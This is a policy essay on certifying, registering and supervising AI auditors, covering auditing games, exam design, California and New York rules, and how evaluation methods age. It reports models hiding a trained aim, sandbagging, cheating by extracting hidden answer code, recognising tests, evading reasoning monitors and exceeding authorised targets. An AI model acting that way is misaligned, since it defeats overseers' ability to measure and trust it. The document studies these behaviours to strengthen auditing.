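The aim concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on documents they had written about 52 fictional flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to exploit most of the flaws. The model then exploited some flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores, not just a list of habits. The researchers then trained it not to admit this aim when a user asked.

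Each team had three days. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data all found the aim. They searched the data, tried to trick the model into revealing the aim, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it.

The fourth team had different people as well as less access, so we can't tell from one failure which mattered more. But an examination that gave candidates only a customer's access might easily fail good auditors. Before using a case, examiners should check that experienced people can solve it with the same access candidates will get.

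A candidate who solved such a case alone would have shown real skill, because they would have had to think of explanations for odd behaviour, look for evidence in several places and find a common cause. But they wouldn't have shown that they could choose the scope of an audit, question staff or notice that a company had withheld a model. The original game was also a weak test of individuals, because one person on a team may have done most of the work. And the training data contained documents that described the flaws in plain English, which is much more help than a real developer's data would usually give.

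All four teams investigated a model that had a flaw, so an auditor who finds fault with every model would do well in that game despite being bad at the job. Taylor, Black and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One group prepared five models, only some of which deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", and another group tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Training the models on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability of those that were sandbagging, but it sometimes also improved those that weren't.

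An examiner could use a case like this to test whether candidates know when to say they can't tell. A candidate who confidently named the models at fault would lose marks, even if the guess was right.

In 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 more models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. They built it mainly to compare auditing tools and AI agents. It would work well for practice but poorly for an examination, because candidates could look up the answers and their AI assistants might have been trained on them. A certifier would need private cases and would have to keep replacing them.

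Candidates should be allowed to use AI agents, because working auditors use them. But a correct answer is then weaker evidence of the candidate's own ability. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its auditing agent found the hidden aim from the original game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the results of many investigations. Current agents are probably better. Examiners should mark the candidate's evidence as well as the answer, and ask candidates to explain how they checked the agent's work.

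The number of cases matters as much as their quality. Suppose candidates only have to say whether each model is sound or faulty, and a good auditor is right 80% of the time. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of passing a test with one model. With eight models and a pass mark of six, the guesser's chance falls to about 14%, while the good auditor passes about 80% of the time. A pass mark of seven would stop nearly all guessers but also fail half the good auditors. Sixteen models with a pass mark of 12 would be fairer, since the good auditor would still pass about 80% of the time and the guesser only 4%. But an investigation like the one in the original game can take three days, so most of these cases would have to be much smaller.

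A four-day examination could combine small cases with tasks from other parts of the job. Evaluators would take the whole examination, while governance examiners could review a longer set of company records instead of working on models.

| Task | Difficulty built into the case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which of 16 small models have a hidden fault | Several are sound, and for at least one the evidence is inconclusive | 2 days |
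| Check whether a company's records are complete | The company has left out an internal project | Half a day |
| Review an analysis by an AI agent | The agent has invented one finding and missed another | Half a day |
| Question a manager | The manager's account conflicts with the records | Half a day |
| Write a short report and defend it | The company's lawyer wants a cautious sentence changed into a reassuring one | Half a day |

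If two assessors each spent three days on every candidate, examining 51 people would take 306 days of assessors' time, or about 61 working weeks. Two auditors could do this within a year if they used the time they would otherwise spend on assessments. That is a tolerable amount of work for a field of that size, though someone would also have to pay for the cases. The company records would take the longest to prepare, and the small models would require the most expertise.

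The first examiners will not have taken the examination themselves. They could start by testing each other, in two groups that take turns preparing cases. If a well-known evaluator failed, the organisers should check whether the case was unfair before questioning the evaluator's ability, but they should publish the overall results either way.

The same cases could serve as proficiency tests for people who already work as auditors. In a proficiency test, organisers who know the right answer give several assessors the same problem and see who solves it. Laboratories already use such tests, and ANAB accredits organisations that run them.

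### The case against certificates

Critics of certificates worry that people will learn the framework instead of how to do the work. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and cite Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If employers reward anyone who can list the parts of ISO/IEC 42001, more people will learn the list. A practical examination is harder to prepare for in this way, but schools would soon work out which faults the examiners tend to plant, so the examiners would have to vary them and sometimes use a fault from a real investigation.

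Certificate requirements can also exclude people the field needs. A researcher who had spent three years finding faults in frontier models couldn't get ISACA's certificate without one of the 16 listed designations, but an accountant in an IT advisory job could take the examination with no research experience. This rule is fair for ISACA's certificate, which was designed for auditors, but it would be a bad rule to write into law. A better scheme would open each endorsement to anyone who passed the practical examination.

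The limited roles that Brundage and colleagues propose for people without accreditation would help too. A chemist who helps with one audit every two years shouldn't need a certificate in audit method. But if uncertified specialists did all the difficult work, the lead auditor's signature would mean very little. The audit report should identify who reached each technical conclusion and whether that person was certified, and the lead auditor should be able to explain why the team accepted it.

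The hardest objection to answer is that it is too early to certify auditors. A syllabus records what its writers thought was important at the time. IAPP's current AIGP syllabus took effect in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack showed what large groups of agents could do together. Some interviewees in *Going pro?* doubted that early certification would improve quality. An out-of-date examination could even lower it by teaching auditors to look in the wrong places.

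Separate endorsements would let a certifier update the fast-changing parts of a certification more often. It could rewrite the endorsement on AI control every year and leave the foundation certificate mostly unchanged, since the principles of evidence and independence change slowly. It could also make technical endorsements expire sooner. Current renewal rules are much less demanding. ISACA requires ten hours of AI training a year, according to *How do I maintain my AAIA?*, and O*NET OnLine lists no re-examination requirement for the credential, so holders never have to show that they can still do the work.

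Legislators can wait to decide whether certificates should be compulsory. Certification could start as voluntary, and its organizers could give the same blind cases to certified and uncertified auditors with similar experience. If the certified auditors found more of the planted faults and raised fewer false alarms, there would be a good argument for requiring at least the lead auditor to hold a certificate. If they did no better, the examination would need changing before any law relied on it.

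## Registering audit firms and supervising them

A certificate shows what an auditor can do, but the auditor's firm decides who works on an audit, how long they have and what goes in the signed report. The firm also wants the client's next contract. Arthur Andersen's auditors were licensed accountants when they approved the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

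An AI audit firm also has duties that no individual can carry out alone. It has to protect a developer's secrets, store evidence for years and have someone outside the team check the conclusions before the report goes out. Regulators therefore need some authority over the firm as well as its staff. California is the first US state to try this.

### California's register

From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a large frontier developer follows its published safety framework would count, because California already requires such developers to follow their frameworks. METR's investigation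 of the Hugging Face attack probably wouldn't have counted, because METR examined how the agents behaved, not whether OpenAI had obeyed the law.

Both individuals and firms can register. Besides basic details, each must file a standard operating procedure and a description of its services in 500 words or fewer. In the procedure, the auditor must name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The auditor may redact trade secrets.

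AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to judge the qualifications that audit firms disclose when they register. A firm with no certifications can register, and the agency must state on its website that registration isn't an endorsement. The law requires each audit team to collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, but in practice the firm decides whether a team does.

The rules on conduct are stricter. A registered firm can't audit a company if it has an interest, other than an ordinary fee, that could reasonably impair its independence. It can't assess a control that it designed or ran for the client. It also can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. For example, a safety researcher who left OpenAI could audit Anthropic the next day, but would have to wait a year to audit their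 own projects at OpenAI.

The protection is much weaker when auditors move to the companies they audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have stopped auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends.

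Each report must describe the limits of the audit, including any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This is a good rule, and METR's published work shows how useful such a description can be. The firm must give the report to the company it audited and keep its evidence for ten years, but the law doesn't require it to publish anything or send the report to the agency. The agency may investigate reports of misconduct, and can remove a firm after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. The law doesn't require routine inspections.

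The law treats licensed accountants differently. If they follow their own profession's standards, the law counts them as meeting its rules on independence and team competence, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. Those standards do require competence, and the board has long experience of disciplining accountants, but it presumably has much less experience of deciding whether an accountant failed to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests.

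Fees could be a problem for small firms. The law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through annual fees but doesn't say how to divide those costs among firms. If the register cost $2 million a year to run and 50 firms registered, an equal split would be $40,000 per firm. That would matter far more to a small non-profit than to a large accounting firm.

### A voluntary tier above the register

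SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, lets an auditor apply for designation as an independent verification organization (IVO). Applicants submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and documents that let the agency check their claims, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from the developer's control.

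This comes closer to a test of competence, though how close depends on criteria the agency still has to write. It could accept a list of CVs as proof of expertise, or ask the applicant's staff to find faults planted in a set of blind cases. The blind cases would be far more informative, and an organisation that examined individual auditors could supply them.

| | AB 1405 registration | SB 813 designation |
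|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit from January 2029 | Nobody, but auditors may apply |
| Evidence of competence | The auditor lists certifications and describes its methods | The agency compares qualifications and methods with its criteria |
| Payment by the audited company | Reasonable fees allowed | Market-rate fees allowed if they don't depend on the result |
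| Reports to the state | Updates within 90 days of a material change | Annual report on methods, governance and funding |
| Grounds for removal | Any violation of the law | Agency procedures, which must consider conflicts, false statements, poor records and security lapses, among others |

The payment rule prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a good result, but an auditor may still want the developer to hire it again next year. Developers also don't have to hire an IVO. Their main legal incentive to do so is that a court hearing a claim about harm from an AI system would treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive. Mondaq (2026) suggests that this might help a developer defend itself, but says its exact meaning is unclear.

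An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and had the state develop minimum safety standards, but legislators removed both provisions on August 24. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the cuts but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. In 2025 it had also objected to mandatory audits because the field lacked audit standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). That description was fair, but a register with conduct rules is one way to start addressing the lack of professional rules, so BSA's objection partly supports AB 1405.

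### The executive order and the November report

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom brought some deadlines forward with Executive Order N-9-26. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that it must complete key work on the register by December 1, 2027. Mondaq gives both May and December for the register, but December fits Asianet Newsable's report. Unregistered firms can still work until 2029.

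The order also called for expert advice on stronger rules. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich served as the outside experts, and the agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 16. It proposes that the state set baseline standards for large frontier developers. Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into tests, assess the developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026).

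The state could also revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An auditor that lost its licence under the new proposal would lose access to the mandatory work. This threat is much more serious than the loss of designation under SB 813, because that designation is optional and an auditor can carry on auditing without it.

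The experts would in effect restore the state standards that legislators had cut less than three months earlier, and add compulsory testing. The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, but will have to persuade some of the colleagues who voted for the weaker law, and probably the next governor, Xavier Becerra.

### New York's experience with hiring software

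New York City already requires audits of some hiring software but doesn't require the auditors to have any training or qualification. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use covered software to screen job applicants must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped to build or use the software, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either.

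For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice for applicants. The other 373 hadn't necessarily broken the law, which covers only software that plays a large part in an employment decision and lets employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that doesn't have to follow it.

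New York City has done little to check whether employers comply with Local Law 144. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller examined how the responsible city department had enforced the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied, because when the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, staff sent 75% of them to the wrong place.

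For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the New York audits and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. Local Law 144 has produced few audits that the public can read, but the Assembly committee says many AI audit firms, including Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI, exist largely because of it.

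AB 1405 is better than Local Law 144 in some respects, because California will know who the auditors are and can remove them. But like Local Law 144, it relies on complaints. Rejected job applicants rarely know that software had a part in the decision, and the public would know even less about a frontier audit whose report went only to the developer. Complaints would most likely come from an audit firm's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. That is useful, but the agency should be able to review a firm's work without waiting for an employee to risk their career by complaining.

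### Accrediting firms

Accreditation bodies assess firms without waiting for a complaint. They use the international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 to assess firms that certify any kind of management system. It covers impartiality, competence and how a firm runs its audits. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors need to know about AI.

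UKAS has been preparing to accredit such firms (UKAS, 2025). It set up a technical committee to define good practice, hired specialists and began witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. In these assessments, its staff watch an audit firm work with a real client. They can see whether an auditor accepts a vague answer or asks for the records, which nobody could learn from the procedure a firm files in California. By September 2025, seven firms were close to accreditation, including BSI and Schellman, and another 12 had applications in progress.

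This is the most developed check on AI audit firms so far, and the firms it covers could do much of an Illinois-type compliance audit. It is a poor fit for groups such as Apollo Research, which run experiments on models. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, is closer to their work because it addresses whether test methods are valid and results are correct. But laboratories usually repeat established methods, while frontier evaluators often have to invent theirs during the assignment, so an assessor would need to judge how they develop a test as well as how they run it.

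Accreditation also repeats the payment problem one level up, since the developer pays the certifier and the certifier pays the accreditation body. UKAS is less exposed to this pressure than an audit firm because it is Britain's only national accreditation body, so firms can't easily threaten to go elsewhere. But its assessors mostly check whether a firm has a sound process, and a firm can follow one and still reach a wrong conclusion.

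### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB registers firms that audit companies listed on US markets, and can fine them, revoke their registration or bar individuals. Each year it inspects every firm with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work.

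In 2024, inspectors found that 39% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. But these firms were registered, employed many licensed accountants, and applied standards far more settled than any in AI, so AI auditors are unlikely to do better if no one checks their work.

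The AI version would be a private non-profit that would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want it outside government so that it can change its methods as quickly as the industry does. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for separate public assessments of how many audits take place and how good they are.

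An AI overseer's inspectors could go further than reading working papers by repeating some of the tests. If an auditor had concluded that a model can't help with a certain kind of cyberattack, they might run the same tests on the same model, then try a few that the auditor didn't. If they got a different answer, they would ask whether the auditor had been careless or two competent teams could reasonably disagree. Nobody yet knows how often competent teams would disagree, so the early results would be valuable even if the overseer punished no one.

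Inspectors need the exact version of the model that the auditor examined to repeat a test. OpenAI had deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack before METR's team arrived. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years but has no similar requirement for developers, who hold the models. An audit law should require developers to preserve each audited version, with its settings and surrounding software, at least until the overseer has had time to inspect the audit.

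The overseer wouldn't need a large staff. The middle estimate for eight developers is eight audits a year at 72 person-weeks each and 24 evaluations at 40 person-weeks each. Suppose inspectors spend six person-weeks reviewing the papers from each audit, repeat one audit in full, and repeat half the work in each of six evaluations. That takes 48 + 72 + 120 = 240 person-weeks, or eight people at 30 weeks a year. The difficulty is that the inspectors would come from the same small pool as the 51 auditors they inspect.

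A small field also makes it hard to withdraw a credential. If only three firms could assess the most capable models, suspending one might leave a developer with no available auditor. Firms would know this and might take the threat of suspension less seriously. American regulators had a similar reason to avoid destroying another large accounting firm after Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four. A regulator of AI auditors would need lesser penalties it could use readily, such as barring a lead auditor, limiting the kinds of audit a firm may accept or requiring a second firm to review its reports.

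### Who pays, and who can refuse access

The White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Under most current proposals, the developer chooses and pays the assessor, as companies do in financial auditing.

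Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared this to the bond-rating business, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators. The fund needn't cost much. At the $464,000 per employee in AVERI's budget, 51 auditors would cost about $24 million a year, or $3 million for each of eight developers. The fund should charge a fixed levy, as the PCAOB does, because developers that contribute voluntarily could still threaten to stop.

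Pooled funding wouldn't remove all the pressure on auditors. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, yet METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reports. A developer can punish a donor-funded evaluator by not inviting it back. A firm that depends on fees could lose its income as well as its access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian described to CNBC what an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

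The California experts suggested that state officials might assign auditors to developers. This would address both problems, as long as developers had to admit whoever the state sent. The state would have to know which firms were competent, and a poor assignment could waste months. It could start by giving each developer a choice of two approved firms, which would leave some room for expertise and personal fit but little room to shop around. Limiting how many years in a row a firm could audit the same developer would also help once there were enough firms to rotate.

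The researchers and evaluators who signed September's open letter instead want developers to use evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. A developer would then find it harder to punish one group for an honest report, since the others might have found the same thing. This approach is attractive but would require many evaluators, and METR is already working for two developers.

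Disclosure costs much less than supervision. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent evaluation groups, has a standard, AEF-1, that covers independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. If evaluators disclose their terms in a common form, a reader can tell whether the developer paid, what it withheld and whether it could block publication. Evaluators can start without waiting for a law. But disclosure doesn't make an evaluator independent, and New York's experience suggests that some companies will disclose very little unless someone checks.

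California's final law also leaves a gap in its cooling-off rules, since an auditor can join the audited company as soon as the work ends. A one-year ban on such moves would suit student auditors, and it would be a reasonable start for other auditors too because they could still work for any other developer. The ban would make recruitment a little harder, and audit firms might have to pay people to accept it.

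### The dispute over OpenAI's staff

Auditors also depend on what a developer's employees are willing to tell them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak blamed their contact with outside evaluators. According to CNBC, Balesni also wrote that former colleagues feared that their personal phones would be searched for messages to the dismissed staff or to outside groups. He worried that this fear would lead OpenAI to cut corners on safety.

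OpenAI disputed this characterisation, saying that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work. The placements it announced in November support the claim that it still wanted assessors inside the company, but they don't show why it dismissed the three. A company that welcomes evaluators might still punish staff for talking to them outside approved channels, or it might have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who mishandled secrets. The public doesn't have the evidence to tell which happened here.

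The laws offer little protection to an employee who answers an evaluator's questions. AB 1405 protects people who report misconduct by an audit firm. California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, protects developers' employees who report serious risks, and the November experts would extend the state's protections to contractors and former employees. But an employee talking to an evaluator often isn't reporting anything. They may only be explaining how a safeguard works, or saying that they don't think it works very well.

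A clear access agreement could prevent some of these disputes without waiting for legislation. It would name the evaluators, list the subjects that staff may discuss with them and provide a channel that managers can't read. It would protect employees from discipline when they used the channel for those subjects, but the company could still act against someone who sent its model weights to a friend. If the company and the employee disagreed about a message, an outside lawyer could read it without showing it to the employee's manager.

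### Private auditors or government inspectors

Government inspectors don't depend on developers for future contracts, and a law can give them the right to enter without a developer's permission. But they don't have that right automatically. Hatheway notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security. A private firm with a legal right of access could see more than a government institute that lacks one.

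Government bodies also answer to politicians. The same centre lost influence when the Trump administration reorganised it, and industry sources told the New York Times that officials had "sidelined" it. Hatheway opposes replacing company discretion with a federal review staffed by intelligence agencies and influenced by the industry. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity or agility. They have a stake in private auditing, but governments would indeed struggle to match METR's salaries.

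A mixture like the one California's experts propose is probably better. Private auditors would do most of the technical work, while the state would license them, receive their full findings and have the power to act. A few government inspectors could repeat some of the tests and investigate serious incidents. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the non-profit that introduced the IVO model in 2025, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the labs for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Freedman has an interest in promoting his model, but the PCAOB's inspection results give his warning some support.

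The overseer could also become too close to the industry. The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned about regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over its own rules, and about regulatory moats, where the rules mainly keep out competitors. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers have useful knowledge, and they may notice when a competitor asks for a rule that suits it. But they may also agree on a standard that all their companies already meet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the two California laws, neither of which requires them to be audited.

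KPMG, one of the four large accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits its inspectors planned to review. KPMG staff then went back and improved the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams. An AI overseer should expect firms to try something similar, so it should choose some inspections at random and apply cooling-off periods to its own staff.

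The easiest way to keep audit rules from shielding large companies from smaller competitors is to limit who has to comply. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lowest of the four assurance levels would cost $300,000–$600,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but could be a large part of a start-up's budget. Anthropic's draft federal bill would cover only companies above a revenue or research-spending threshold, and a similar threshold would exempt most small developers. Small audit firms need protection too. A state could charge registration fees in proportion to a firm's income and let a team of specialists qualify for one kind of evaluation without offering the full range of services that a large accounting firm does.

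## Keeping skills current and automating part of the work

The knowledge an auditor shows in a certification exam may not stay useful for long. METR enlarged its main set of test tasks in January 2026, and by May the set was too easy to measure the best model precisely. The same progress in AI has produced tools that can do part of an audit, though people still have to check the results.

### How quickly methods aged in 2026

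METR uses its tasks to estimate a model's time horizon. It measures how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts how often the model succeeds at tasks of each length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate this length.

In January, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its February 2026 progress report already described the larger set as nearly saturated. In March, METR warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting had lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%. On May 8, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above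 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June was harder still to interpret, because the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left those attempts out, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last figure. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

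*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, is METR's next update. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An auditor who learned METR's method in January would therefore need to learn, by the end of the year, how to decide before a test how to count cheating and how to show how much the result depends on that decision. For open-ended tasks, they would also need to get human markers to score work consistently, because a program often can't check the answer.

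Public benchmarks became outdated just as fast. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench.

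But the ARC-AGI-3 score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the higher one is probably closer to what a user with good software could achieve. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to keep relearning elicitation, or how to get a model to perform as well as it can.

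Models that recognise tests cause a different problem. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model from one training run. Signs that the model thought it was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that, in some tests, the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

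OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. The two organizations may also have tested different things.

Newer models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so auditors can't rely on the reasoning record to show whether a model knew it was being tested. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce replied that sampling real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so auditors will have to learn to sample records of real use and to build more convincing simulations.

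### Skills that last and skills that expire

The principles of experimental design change much more slowly than individual experiments do. An auditor who understands why METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ can ask the same question about next year's model. Skill in handling evidence also stays useful, because an auditor will always need to show where a file came from and who has changed it.

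Interviewing may even become more important as benchmarks fail. METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic took 11 weeks and drew partly on interviews and informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A good interviewer would ask what kind of work they had in mind and how they estimated the time it would have taken without AI, and these questions will still be useful when the model is obsolete.

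Judging a safety argument is another lasting skill. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem, or that Astra was better at recognising the test. An auditor should ask for evidence that would distinguish between these explanations, such as records of what Astra does in ordinary use.

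Redwood Research made a related criticism of Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview: if training had left the model misaligned, meaning that it had aims Anthropic didn't intend, the assessment of its alignment would probably be less reliable too. Suppose ten of 100 models are misaligned, and a test catches eight of them without any false alarms. Two of the 92 models that pass are misaligned, or about 2%. If the misaligned models are good at hiding and the test catches only three, seven of the 97 that pass are misaligned, or about 7%, but the passing models look the same in both cases.

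The table suggests how often a certifier or employer should check each skill.

| Skill | What changes | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design and statistics | The examples, but little of the reasoning | Every three years |
| Evidence handling | Storage and access systems | Every three years |
| Interviewing | Technical vocabulary | Every three years, in an observed interview |
| Judging a safety argument | The arguments developers rely on | Every three years, with a recent case |
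| Elicitation methods | Harnesses, prompts and training techniques | Every year |
| Use of testing tools | Features and known faults | Every year, and after a major new version |
| Knowledge of particular benchmarks | Whether the best models still fail any of the tasks | Before each use |

### How often to renew a certificate

Auditors renew ISACA's AI audit certificate every three years. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added five of OpenAI's main models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to its log of time-horizon measurements, or about one every two months. At that pace, an auditor would see about 18 new OpenAI models between renewals.

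The models also become much more capable. Newsroom America reported that METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that frontier models could complete doubling every four months. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold in one year and 512-fold in three. The trend may not last that long, and it mostly describes tasks that a program can mark. But even an annual examination would often test auditors on methods designed for much weaker models.

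Renewing every qualification every few months would waste time that auditors could spend on audits. Renewing the foundation certificate every three years would be enough, with technical specialists also completing a new case each year. Of the 51 auditors in the earlier middle estimate, about 17 would be technical specialists. If two assessors each spent a day on every specialist's case, the annual check would take 34 days of assessors' time. A specialist who had just spent four months testing models inside a developer could submit that work instead of a new case, since they might know more about current methods than the examiners.

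Some updates are needed sooner than the next annual check. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and should lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Certifiers could treat audit methods the same way. For example, if a new model regularly recognised a standard test, the certifier could withdraw approval of the test and tell auditors what to use instead, without suspending those who had learned the old one.

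Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. People can't do continuous monitoring by hand, so auditors will need AI tools for it.

### What AI can do in an audit

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool of the same name that generates test scenarios from a researcher's description in ordinary language. In one example, which tests whether a model tries to protect its current goals, a wealth-management firm asks an AI adviser for help, and the firm's files show that an update tomorrow will make the adviser push risky investments on every client. One AI model plays the firm, invents the files and talks to the model being tested. Another AI model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales, including deception and self-preservation,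 so the researcher can read the most worrying transcripts first.

Anthropic had spent more than an afternoon building an evaluation of how much models rely on their written reasoning. Rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes, though the second attempt presumably benefited from the first. Petri could also approximately reproduce the results of a joint exercise with OpenAI. AI agents can also repeat an investigation from the same starting point, which a person who has learned the answer can't do.

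Tools are less useful for deciding what to test. Anthropic said in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and that a person should stay involved. More than a year later, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful.

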